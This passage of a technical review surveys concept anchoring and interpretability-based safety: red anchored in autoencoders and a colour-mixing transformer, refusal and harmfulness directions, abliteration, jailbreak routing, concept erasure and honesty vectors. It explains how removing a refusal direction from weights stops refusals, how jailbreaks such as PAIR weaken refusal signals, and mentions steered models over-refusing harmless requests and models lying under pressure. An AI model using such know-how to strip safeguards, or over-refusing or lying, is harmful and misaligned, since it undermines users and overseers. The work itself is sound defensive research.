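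Fraser and Wielopolski tested two ways of removing red. Suppression subtracts the component of the activation along the anchor while the network runs. Pure red lies almost exactly on the anchor, so almost nothing is left, and the decoder's output depends on its biases. If that output is middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the mean squared error on pure red, (1, 0, 0), is

⅓[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = ¼.

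The measured error for red was 0.284, while lime, purple, cyan, black, grey and white showed no measurable change. Fraser and Wielopolski describe ¼ as a theoretical bound, but it is an estimate that depends on the decoder's biases, and the measured error exceeds it. Red came out as dark grey in this model, and a uniform grey of brightness 0.085 would give the same error. The errors in two other models were 0.23 and 0.21.

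Weight ablation, which is meant to be permanent, zeroes the encoder weights that write to the anchored coordinate and the decoder weights that read from it. The model then scales the remaining activation to unit length, so small values in the other coordinates can become large. For example, if the encoder turns pure red into (5, 0.1, −0.05, 0), ablation leaves (0, 0.1, −0.05, 0), which normalisation stretches to (0, 0.89, −0.45, 0). The decoder then receives a full-strength signal for some unrelated colour.

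If that colour is random, with each channel uniform between 0 and 1, the expected error is

⅓ E[(1 − r)² + g² + b²] = ⅓(⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = ⅓.

The final design had a measured error of 0.343, close to the average of ⅓ expected from random colours, but this doesn't confirm that the colour is random. A network that always turned red into black, yellow or magenta would also have an error of exactly ⅓. The error from a single random colour would vary around ⅓ with a standard deviation of 0.17, so close agreement in one model could be luck.

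### Why deleting red also deleted cyan

In the first design, which used attraction alone, weight ablation raised the error by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan. The network had placed cyan, the complement of red, at the opposite end of the same axis. *Experiment 2.8*, a notebook from the project, describes the coordinate as representing "warmth", with red at one end. The anchor had fixed red's position but had not reserved the axis for red, so zeroing the coordinate removed both ends. An activation near (−1, 0, 0, 0) loses as much as one near (1, 0, 0, 0).

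Suppression spared cyan because the full formula, given in the paper's appendix, scales the subtraction by max(0, ẑ·v), which is zero for any activation pointing away from red. A change to the weights has no such condition and applies whichever way the activation points.

The same problem could arise with a safety concept. If a developer anchored harmful requests to one end of an axis and training placed safety advice at the other, deleting the axis would remove both.

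To fix the problem, Fraser and Wielopolski added two repelling terms. An anti-subspace term pushed all samples off the first axis, and an anti-anchor term pushed them away from the direction opposite red. Ablation then raised the error on red by 0.34 and left the error on cyan unchanged. The new design also had a fifth coordinate and a deeper encoder and decoder, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from repulsion. Repulsion is a plausible cause because it acts directly on the end of the axis that cyan had occupied, but a five-coordinate network without repulsion would have tested this.

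The approach also works for a concept that needs more than one direction. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to a plane and then ablated both its coordinates. The error rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, and stayed at zero for black, grey and white.

### How much the results vary between runs

The errors of 0.284 and 0.343 come from selected models. For each design, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 autoencoders from different random seeds. They kept the models that no other run matched or beat on all three of selectivity, reconstruction and organisation, and reported the one with the highest selectivity, measured by the R² introduced earlier.

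The selected models had an R² of 0.99 for suppression and 0.98 for ablation. Across all 60 runs, suppression averaged 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a typical run was nearly as good as the best. Ablation averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Training put red in the intended place every time, but how well ablation worked depended on the seed, which is a problem for a developer who trains one large model and can't choose the best of 60.

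Much of this variation comes from the normalisation step, which stretches whatever the deletion leaves behind. In July 2026, Fraser reported a fix on *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, the project's page on the research-funding site Manifund. The large differences between seeds disappear if the developer specifies what a deleted concept should turn into.

The funding proposal presents predictable side effects as the method's main advantage, because a developer could use the geometry to calculate the damage before removing anything. The argument is sound for suppression. Removing the component along the anchor changes an activation by the cosine of its angle to the anchor. If the decoder is roughly linear over that range, the squared error grows with the square of the cosine. A colour with a cosine of 0.7 should have about half the error of pure red.

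For ablation, Fraser and Wielopolski found by measurement that the error followed the cube of similarity. They offer only a hypothesis for why, so the ablation R² measures how well a fitted curve describes the damage. Even for suppression, calculating the damage requires the activations of the other concepts. Similarity alone can predict the damage only if similar inputs end up at proportionate angles to the anchor, which happened with colours but is not guaranteed.

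Fraser and Wielopolski show that anchoring makes clean removal possible. They did not compare it with training an ordinary autoencoder, finding its red direction afterwards and removing that, so their results do not show that anchoring works better than measuring a learned direction.

### Anchoring red in a transformer

In 2026, Fraser applied the method to a small transformer that learned to mix colours. The model trained on equations such as "red + blue = purple", which covered 216 colours. Each colour was represented by an arbitrary token, so the model never received any red, green or blue values. Even without an anchor, linear probes could recover the colours' positions in the RGB cube from the model's activations, so it had learned the geometry from the equations alone. The residual stream had 64 dimensions, and every activation was scaled to unit length.

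Fraser anchored red to the first axis at every layer. The labels applied to whole equations and didn't show which token was red, much as a developer might label a passage as deceptive without marking the deceptive words. About 0.12 percent of the training lines had a label. Pure red accounted for 31 percent of the labelled lines, and the ten reddest colours for 85 percent.

Red moved to the chosen axis, and accuracy on the mixing task stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored model's. But the anchor also pulled the other colours toward the axis. The loss averaged the pull over every position, so a label on "red + blue = purple" pulled the activations for blue, the plus sign and the equals sign toward the anchor as strongly as the activation for red. When the first operand was red, the activations at every position in the equation aligned with the anchor, so a monitor reading that axis could have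 detected that the equation contained red but not which position it was in.

Fraser used two remedies. An anti-subspace term pushed all activations off the axis and restored the separation between red and the other colours. The second remedy changed how the loss combined positions. Instead of the plain average, Fraser used mellowmax pooling, a soft minimum:

−(1/β) log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−βdᵢ) ),

where dᵢ is the anchor loss at position i, n is the number of positions and β controls how sharply the pull concentrates. Suppose one position has a loss of 0.2 and four others have a loss of 1. A plain average gives each of them 20 percent of the pull. With β = 5, the closest position receives 93 percent.

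In these experiments, pooling moved most of the alignment to the red operand, although it could have reinforced the wrong token because it strengthens whichever alignment comes first. When either operand could trigger the label, the pull concentrated on whichever one was red. According to the Manifund updates, this was as selective as restricting the loss to the correct position by hand.

The method still needed some tuning. A survey of settings showed that the anchor weight could stay constant and that half of the training passes were unnecessary, but the repulsion weight still needed a schedule. A constant repulsion weight with the same total strength lost the grading between related colours. Only the softest pooling Fraser tried kept that grading in every run. Alignment rose with redness in an S-shaped curve, and Fraser was unsure whether this was the right shape.

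These experiments tested where the model represented red, but not whether red could be removed. As of the latest update, from about August 2026, Fraser had not yet tried suppressing or ablating red in a transformer, and the page had no newer update by 19 November. Removal needs its own test because the first autoencoder design also put red in the right place, but ablating red still destroyed cyan.

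Using the same axis at every layer may constrain bigger models more. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured 17 concepts in 29 language models and found that their directions rotate substantially from layer to layer while the model assembles the concept. The earlier argument that choosing a direction does no damage relied on a single rotation of the whole residual stream. If a concept points in different directions at different layers, no single rotation can bring them all onto one axis, so anchoring at every layer changes how the network computes the concept. The damage was negligible in a small colour-mixing model, but nobody yet knows how much there would be when anchoring harmfulness in a large one. Anchoring at only one layer would avoid the problem, and Fraser plans to compare layers next.

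### The case for anchoring early

Fraser and Wielopolski give four reasons for placing a concept during training instead of finding it afterwards. One is that networks lose plasticity early, so their structure becomes hard to change. They cite work on critical learning periods, but they anchored from the start of training in all their own experiments, so they did not test the claim.

Evidence from language models is mixed. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety data. This data included harmful passages rewritten with warnings, refusals of harmful requests, and tags marking unsafe text. With ordinary sampling, the models that were safest straight after pretraining had trained only on safe text for the first 20 or 60 percent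 of the tokens, then received the safety data. The models that received it after 20 percent also did well after fine-tuning on maths problems.

Starting at the beginning had different benefits. It made safe and harmful text easier to separate with a linear probe on the final layer, and it worked best with a decoding method that drops continuations likely to lead to an unsafe tag. Sam and colleagues changed the data without fixing a direction, so this is only indirect evidence about anchors. It suggests that an early start helps with reading and steering a concept but does not always produce the safest behaviour. It also shows that cleaner separation inside the model does not guarantee robustness to attack.

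Another reason is that related concepts tend to cluster, so anchoring one should organise its neighbours. The autoencoder results support this, since orange and other warm colours ended up at intermediate distances from red. In the transformer, this tendency caused a problem because unrelated colours moved too, until Fraser added repulsion. Colours also have an unusually clear structure, in which three numbers per colour determine how similar any two are. No comparable measure exists for how close a persuasive essay is to a deceptive one.

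Fraser and Wielopolski also argue that interventions are more reliable when a concept's location is known. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the autoencoder work, describes this as a problem of completeness, because a researcher who finds and suppresses several features for a concept can't be sure there are no others. Anchoring solves this in the autoencoder because activations are constrained to unit length. If an activation points exactly along the anchor, its other coordinates are all zero, so they can't hold a second copy of the concept.

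An activation in a language model can't align perfectly with one concept's anchor, because it also encodes the topic, the grammar and much else. If a unit-length activation has a cosine of 0.9 with the anchor, the part at right angles to the anchor still has a length of 0.44, which is large enough to hold another copy of the concept. The autoencoder's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to language models, where developers would want it.

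The last reason is that safety concepts are a small share of what a large model represents. Researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and only a small subset related to safety. Anchoring a few concepts should therefore leave general ability intact. The transformer's accuracy is consistent with this, but it had only one anchor, which is the easy case. Each further anchor also fixes the angles between anchors, and Fraser and Wielopolski expect the competing terms to make training harder at some point. The number of features is also a poor measure of how much a model depends on them. Much of what a chat model does may draw on its representation of harm, even if that representation is tiny.

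### Routes around the anchor

In the autoencoder, all information passes through four or five numbers, so deleting a coordinate there cuts the only path. In a transformer, later layers can attend to earlier tokens where the concept appeared, and the residual stream can carry a copy of the concept in directions that the anchor does not cover. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether anchoring would prevent this kind of bypass.

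*Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) argues that when a model reliably receives a feature at one location, keeping a second copy wastes capacity, so training tends to remove it. In the experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, was trained to use feature flags at fixed positions in its residual stream. The same might happen with sparse anchoring, but its signal is weaker because it labels only about one example in a thousand.

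Repulsion could even encourage the network to keep a second copy of a concept outside its anchored direction. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* argues that the method does not teach networks to hide concepts, since no loss term discourages the network from representing them. That is true of the anchor term, but the anti-subspace term acts on every sample, and 92 percent of the appearances of pure red have no label. For those samples, the only direct pressure from the anchoring terms is to move red off its own axis. Reducing the repulsion later in training limits this effect. To test whether a copy remains, one could remove the anchored direction from the transformer and train a new probe to look for red in what is left.

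Deletion may also leave traces. In the earlier example, ablation shrank the activation for pure red from a length of about 5 to 0.11 before normalisation lengthened it again. An attacker with the weights could look for inputs whose activations are unusually short before normalisation and learn which concept the developer had removed. Fraser and Wielopolski say their clean geometry might make this easier, but they don't know whether it would lead to a practical attack.

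Nobody has yet tried to restore a deleted concept by fine-tuning. Zeroing the weights on both sides of a coordinate also makes their gradients zero, so plain gradient descent can't reactivate the coordinate unless the attacker first resets its weights to nonzero values. The model could still relearn the concept in the remaining coordinates. The experiments included no attacks through prompts, activations or weights, so they don't measure tamper resistance.

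Language also makes labelling harder. A colour's three numbers determine whether it is red, but people disagree about whether a passage is deceptive, and the answer can depend on context. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling whole passages by their source or with an automated classifier, then applying a weak pull to every token. They expect concepts with a more complicated shape to need a larger share of labelled examples. The transformer tolerated equation-level labels, which is encouraging, although those labels were noisy versions of a clear fact.

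Fraser has not yet anchored harmfulness or honesty in any model. An earlier plan, Manifund's *Concept-anchored representation engineering for alignment*, listed deception and harmfulness as targets for language models. The current plan, *SCA2*, which Fraser published on GitHub as z0u, begins with more work on colour mixing. One planned experiment will test whether suppression can stop a model from completing an equation while leaving it able to judge whether a given answer is correct. Such a model would be a small-scale version of one that recognises harmful behaviour but can't produce it. The plan then moves to small language models, starting with sentiment, formality and refusal. Sycophancy is the leading candidate for the first real safety target.

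## Harmfulness and refusal directions that ordinary training produces

Developers train most chat models on behaviour alone and let gradient descent determine the internal geometry, so these models are the baseline for judging an anchor. If ordinary training already produced one stable, readable direction for harmfulness, choosing the direction in advance would add little. Researchers have found harmfulness directions in many models and can recover one from about a hundred examples per class. But the direction they find depends on the method they use, and recognising a harmful request is separate from refusing it.

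### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer for each of the template tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. They then used separate validation prompts to pick the vector that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour.

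Adding the chosen vector at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Subtracting the projection onto the vector throughout the network made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stop refusing. Anyone with the weights can make this change permanent with a small edit to them, without further training.

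Such a compact direction is convenient for developers, who can measure an activation along it with one dot product and shift the activation with one addition. It is also a single point of failure. If every refusal of a harmful request depends on this one projection, removing it prevents them all while leaving the model's thousands of other dimensions available for everything else.

Removing the refusal direction eliminates only part of some models' refusals. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B fulfilled 22.6 percent of the harmful requests in a benchmark when it ran with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and 79.9 percent when it ran without one. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2 percent with the system prompt and 74.8 percent without it. The system prompt gives open models little protection, since an attacker with the weights can leave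 it out.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly ended refusals of harmful requests, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction measured on a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal much more broadly.

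### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful instructions with harmless ones. The models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions, so that contrast alone can't show whether a direction represents harm or the decision to refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it, then steered models with each. In one test, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Chat models often begin compliant replies with "Certainly", so this wording pairs a judgment of harm with a word associated with compliance. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to judge harmless requests harmful. Steering along the refusal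 direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the judgment. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is a poor proxy for harmfulness, although researchers often use it as one.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the two signals to different parts of the network. Each transformer layer adds two vectors to the residual stream, one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The study covered 18 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

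To measure recognition, they trained linear probes on the vector that each module adds and tested how well the probes separated harmful from harmless prompts. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into a score z for every token in the vocabulary, as the network's final step does, and computed

log Σᵣ exp(zᵣ) − log Σ꜀ exp(z꜀),

where r runs over tokens typical of refusals and c over tokens typical of compliance. The change in this quantity when a module adds its vector is the amount of refusal that the module "writes". The average change on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones gives the part that responds to harm.

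Probes on attention outperformed probes on MLPs in all 36 models, with the largest advantage in early layers. MLPs wrote more harm-specific refusal than attention in all 18 instruction-tuned models, mostly near the end of the network. Instruction tuning did not systematically improve the probes, so the base models already separated harmful from harmless prompts. Tuning strengthened the MLPs' refusal writing in all 18 pairs of base and tuned models. The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23 percent of the MLPs' positive writing in base models and 64 percent in tuned ones. In six models that reason before they answer, probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but refusal writing stayed weak until the answer began.

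The refusal score treats every layer as if the network were about to choose a token, which suits late layers better than early ones. An early layer could prepare a refusal in a form the score misses, so refusal may seem concentrated in late layers partly because of how it is measured. Weng and colleagues provide firmer support with an intervention that measured the score only at the end of the network. They altered attention vectors in earlier layers, which shifted the final score. Restoring the original MLP vectors downstream removed much more of the shift than restoring the attention vectors did.

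The separation helps explain why jailbreaks work in different ways. ReNeLLM, an attack that wraps a harmful request inside another task, left a weak recognition signal. Two other attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, left more recognition but still produced little refusal writing. Weng and colleagues used both signals to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both to a prompt. On jailbreaks that had worked before, this reduced the success rate from 96.0 to 35.2 percent. On harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused, it reduced refusals from 88.7 to 55.7 percent. Routers that used only one of the signals had higher average error. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions.

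A developer who wants to anchor "harm" therefore has to decide which signal to anchor. The recognition signal is most distinctive in early attention, while refusal forms in late MLPs where the answer begins. If Weng and colleagues are right, anchoring recognition alone would fix the location of a signal that ordinary training already produces and leave its weaker link to refusal unchanged.

### How much the direction depends on the method

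Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a harmfulness direction in 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model with the refusal direction removed from its weights.

Every prompt on the main harmful list ended in a full stop and almost none on the main benign list did, so a check for final punctuation separated the lists almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before measuring anything. Arditi and colleagues drew on the same two sources, but they chose their vector by its effect on refusals, which guards against accidental differences like this one better than choosing it by detection accuracy.

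The best method for fitting a direction averaged an AUROC of 0.982 with 100 examples per class. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random benign one. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of benign prompts, this method caught 79.7 percent of harmful ones. The difference in means had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6 percent. AUROC in the abliterated models was within 0.003 of that in the instruction-tuned models, which is further evidence that removing refusal leaves recognition of harmful prompts in place.

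Directions also transferred between versions of a model, with one exception. For the results in the table, Llorente-Saguer measured the difference in means in each base model and used it on the instruction-tuned version. The last two columns give the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

| Family | Angle between base and tuned directions | AUROC with base direction | Caught with base direction (%) | Caught with tuned model's own direction (%) |
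|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 59.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 17.5 | 75.1 |

As in the earlier 60-degree example, the cosine of the rotation angle explains much of the pattern. A 39-degree rotation leaves 78 percent of the gap along the old direction, and a 73-degree rotation leaves 29 percent. Gemma-3 still separated harmful prompts well along its new direction, so instruction tuning had moved the signal without destroying it. Nobody has explained why this happened in only one model family. Later fine-tuning can cause similar drift.

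Two ways of measuring the direction in the same model can give directions that differ just as much. One method takes the activation at the last template token, as is usual for the refusal direction. Another takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart. Removing the last-token direction reduced the AUROC of last-token detection by 0.19 to 0.40 but changed the AUROC of the other method by at most 0.02. Yet each direction also detected harm in activations extracted by the other method, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99.

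Part of the disagreement may come from keeping the largest values, which can combine numbers from several tokens into a vector that the network never computed at any of them. The result also depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating the residual stream would change it. The 73-degree angle therefore reflects differences in both token position and formula. Zhao and colleagues' directions are easier to compare because both come from activations at individual tokens.

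These detectors take little compute but are not the most accurate. On the same prompts and at the same false-alarm rate, the dedicated classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2 percent of harmful requests, and WildGuard, another dedicated classifier, caught 99.6 percent. The main models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, but results were similar in Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion. Llorente-Saguer did not test prompts designed to evade detection.

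### What remains after subtracting general harmfulness

A single harmfulness direction may not capture the differences between kinds of harm. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, using three instruction-tuned models and 11 categories of harm, including malware, privacy violation and adult content. For each category, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that matched in topic and form but differed in intent. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the harmless prompt asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. This close matching makes the resulting vectors less likely to reflect topic or punctuation.

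For each category they computed a difference-in-means vector v, and from a mixture of all categories they computed a general harmfulness direction g. They then subtracted the general part:

v − (v·g)g.

The category residual is what remains of v after subtracting its component along g, so it is at right angles to g. For example, if v is (2, 1) and g is (1, 0), the residual is (0, 1).

If g captured everything harmful about a request, the residual would contain only information about its subject matter. To test this, Park and colleagues added each residual to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Four others, including privacy violation and physical harm, had smaller positive effects, and the rest had little effect.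 The categories ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97.

The residuals could also cause refusals, but this effect was less consistent across models, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.80. Within each model, the categories whose residuals raised harmful judgments most also tended to cause the most refusals, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.94. The exceptions included two categories in Qwen2.5-7B. The residual for hate and harassment raised harmful judgments by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0 percent of requests, while the residual for illegal activity raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points and made it refuse 7.1 percent.

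A residual is perpendicular to the general harmfulness direction at the layer where it is added, but it usually moved later activations closer to that direction than random perpendicular vectors did. A later layer can cause this by mixing coordinates. For example, if it adds half of the second coordinate to the first, the residual (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), whose cosine with (1, 0) is 0.45. Removing a general harm direction at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays removed. Similarly, two anchors that are perpendicular in one layer may not stay perpendicular in the next unless training enforces the separation there too.

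### Different vectors, one circuit

Researchers can also train a steering vector instead of computing it from means. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared three refusal vectors at the same layer of each model. One was a difference in means, one was trained on text that shows the desired behaviour, and one was trained on pairs of contrasting responses. All three could switch refusal on or off, but the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

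To see how the vectors worked, Cheng and colleagues scored the connections between the network's modules by how much of the steering effect each one carried. About 10 percent of the connections were enough to reproduce 85 percent of the effect. The circuits, or sets of connections, found with different vectors overlapped by roughly 90 percent or more, and the circuit found with one vector transmitted most of the effect of another. Random circuits twice as large transmitted less than 10 percent of the effect.

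Low cosines and shared circuits are compatible if the circuit responds to only part of each vector. Write the vectors as

s₁ = r + a and s₂ = r + b,

where r is the part that the circuit uses and a and b are leftovers at right angles to r and to each other. If s₁ and s₂ have equal length, their cosine is |r|²/|s₁|². With a cosine of 0.25, the shared part has half the length of either vector. Even a cosine of 0.10 allows a shared part with 32 percent of the length, and it is well above the 0.018 or so that is typical of random directions in Llama 3.2 3B's 3,072 dimensions. The circuit could then respond to s₁ and s₂ in the same way, while the cosine counts leftovers that make no difference to refusal.

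Cheng and colleagues found some direct support for this account. They could set 85 to 96 percent of a vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect, and the most important coordinates overlapped between methods more than chance would predict. Still, random circuits are a weak control, because the same connections might carry almost any vector added at that layer, whether or not it concerns refusal. Steering vectors for unrelated behaviours would test this, but the experiments covered only refusal.

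Other work also finds that more than one direction can control refusal. Joad and colleagues steered with each of their 11 directions and got nearly the same trade-off, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can each control refusal.

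Calling any one of these vectors the concept's true direction is therefore misleading. A vector can steer well even if most of its length has no effect, but it could be a poor probe, because projecting activations onto it would also measure whatever they contain along the part that has no effect. Low cosine similarities can also overstate how far a concept has drifted. A fixed anchor would determine which direction the training loss favours, but the network's circuits could still respond to other directions.

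### Erasing a concept or concentrating it

*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, asks whether an intervention can find and remove the harmful concept itself. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind the frozen simplex frame, gave the proofs and experiments in an earlier version, *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*

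They begin with the criterion that an intervention that has correctly located the harmful concept should remove all trace of it from the activations and leave benign abilities intact.

The next premise is that linear erasure can meet this criterion when the concept is linear. Let z be 1 for harmful inputs and 0 for benign ones, let p be the share of harmful inputs, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean activations of the two classes. An affine map, which replaces h with Ph + b, defeats every linear probe if Ph has zero covariance with z. Since

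Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

the condition is P(μ₁ − μ₀) = 0, and removing the difference-in-means direction satisfies it. The cost is any benign information along that direction. If there is none, the erasure loses nothing useful.

The erased activations have zero covariance with the concept, which is a weaker property than the independence Yang and colleagues describe. Suppose benign activations all sit at 0 on a line, and harmful ones sit at −1 and +1 equally often. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the covariance is zero, but every harmful input can still be identified by its distance from 0.

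They then argue that erasure fails for concepts with curved boundaries, and their plots suggest that jailbreaks have such a boundary. According to their theorem, any map that makes the activations independent of the concept distorts them more than replacing them all with their overall average, which would destroy all information.

The theorem as stated in 2025 is false. Suppose activations are h = (z, u), where z is now −1 or +1 and marks harm, u is −1 or +1 and marks something benign, and all four combinations are equally common. Setting the first coordinate to 0 gives (0, u), which is independent of harm and lies at an average squared distance of 1 from the original. Replacing every activation with the average, (0, 0), increases that distance to 2. The proof wrongly assumes that an activation that doesn't depend on the concept doesn't vary at all.

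Lossless erasure can still be possible when the boundary is curved. Suppose the activations for harmful inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 and those for benign inputs on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre, and the topic is given by the angle and spread evenly around both circles. Rescaling every activation to the same radius removes harmfulness and keeps the topic. Linear erasure does nothing here, because both classes have the same mean.

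Erasing a concept unavoidably removes some benign information when that information depends on the concept. If chemistry questions are harmful more often than cooking questions, any representation that records the exact topic also gives some clue about harm. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) cites an information-theoretic analysis with a weaker conclusion, that perfect erasure without loss of usefulness is often impossible.

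The practical part of the argument still holds even though the theorem is faulty. Linear tools can miss a concept with a curved boundary, so retraining the model to make the boundary straighter may help. The proposed method, COCA, does this by changing the training data. A stronger model, GPT-4o, rewrites the example responses so that each one contains reasoning about the request, a list of the concepts in it and an assessment of whether any are unsafe, followed by a refusal or an answer. The loss contains no target for the activations, so any concentration of the concept is a by-product of training on these responses.

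To explain why the concept should concentrate, Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified model with one output for the concept and another for the reply. They derive that, once training has settled, Cov(h, z) is a multiple of the concept classifier's weight vector, and they take this to mean that the information about harm has collected in a linear subspace. But for a yes-or-no concept, the covariance is a single vector in any model, as the formula above shows. The derivation adds only that this vector lines up with the classifier, assuming a linear approximation and activations that scatter equally in all directions. It doesn't exclude curved traces like those in the earlier examples.

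The experimental results are better than the theory. Yang and colleagues trained models on either ordinary or COCA data with LoFiT, which learns small vectors to add inside the attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, COCA reduced the average success rate of six jailbreaks from 44.9 to 10.4 percent, while average scores on maths and coding rose from 43.6 to 44.3 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 40.0 to 16.9 percent. Replacing the specific concepts in the training data with one generic phrase raised attack success by 3.5 to 36 points, depending on the attack.

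The gain may come mostly from reasoning before answering. Training with the same LoFiT method on another group's reasoning data gave jailbreak rates of 17.1 percent in Llama and 18.6 percent in Qwen, so COCA's advantage in Qwen was less than two percentage points. The evidence for concentration is a plot in which harmful and benign prompts look better separated. A stronger test would remove the harmfulness direction from the retrained model and check whether a new probe could still detect harm.

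Erasing all trace of harmfulness from a model's activations would also leave it unable to tell which requests to refuse. COCA instead improves refusals by training the model to name the harm. If this training gathers harmfulness into one direction, and refusals come to depend on that direction, an attacker with the weights would again have a single direction to remove. Yang and colleagues tested only attacks through prompts, so their results don't show how serious that weakness would be.

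## Training a model toward an honesty vector

A developer can measure a direction in a trained model, hold it fixed, and fine-tune the model toward it. Honesty is a useful test case because one experiment compared training toward a fixed honesty vector with training on correct answers alone.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) calls a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true. A model trained on old news can be honest and still name the wrong president. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by asking a model neutral questions to find the answer it gives consistently, then putting it under pressure to lie and checking whether it contradicts that answer.

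### A different target for each input

Zou and colleagues introduced low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which fine-tunes a model toward targets computed from a frozen copy. For each training example, the frozen copy processes a plain version x, a version x⁺ with a prompt to be honest, and a version x⁻ with a prompt to be dishonest. If h is the frozen copy's activation at a given layer, the target is

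t = h(x) + α[h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)] + βv,

where v is an optional fixed vector and α and β set the strength of each part. For example, suppose h(x) is (3, 1), h(x⁺) is (4, 1) and h(x⁻) is (2, 2). The contrast between the honest and dishonest versions is (2, −1), so with α = 0.5 and β = 0 the target is (4, 0.5).

The loss is the distance between t and the trained model's activation on the plain version, counted only at the response tokens. Training changes small matrices added to the attention weights, and the developer can merge these matrices into the model afterwards. As a result, the model's activations without an honesty prompt move toward those it would have had with one. Circuit breakers also use a frozen copy of the model, but they push harmful activations away from their original values.

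With β = 0, the loss uses a separate contrast for each input instead of a single honesty direction. Zou and colleagues found that these contrasts controlled models better than one fixed vector, which shifts every input the same way.

On MASK, LoRRA raised the honesty score by 6.6 points in Llama-2-7B and 13.1 points in Llama-2-13B. Ren and colleagues also tried a one-sentence system prompt asking for honest answers, which raised the scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. Training toward internal targets therefore beat the prompt only in the larger model, and both models still lied in many cases.

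### One fixed vector in Llama 2

Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, trained Llama-2-13b-chat toward a fixed honesty vector. To find the vector, he showed the model true and false claims, each in two versions. One version told the model to pretend to be always honest and supplied the correct answer, "A" for true or "B" for false. The other told it to pretend to be dishonest when that served it, and supplied the wrong answer. The vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on the two versions, scaled to unit length.

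Ackerman took the vector from the newline just before the word "Answer". In this kind of model, an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the supplied answer could not affect it. Each claim also appeared in both versions, so its content cancels out of the average, leaving the effect of the instruction to play an honest or dishonest character. The vector may represent an intention to be honest, but it may also partly reflect role-play or the instruction's wording.

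Fine-tuning left out the characters and used the loss

0.5 · (1 − cos(h, v))/2,

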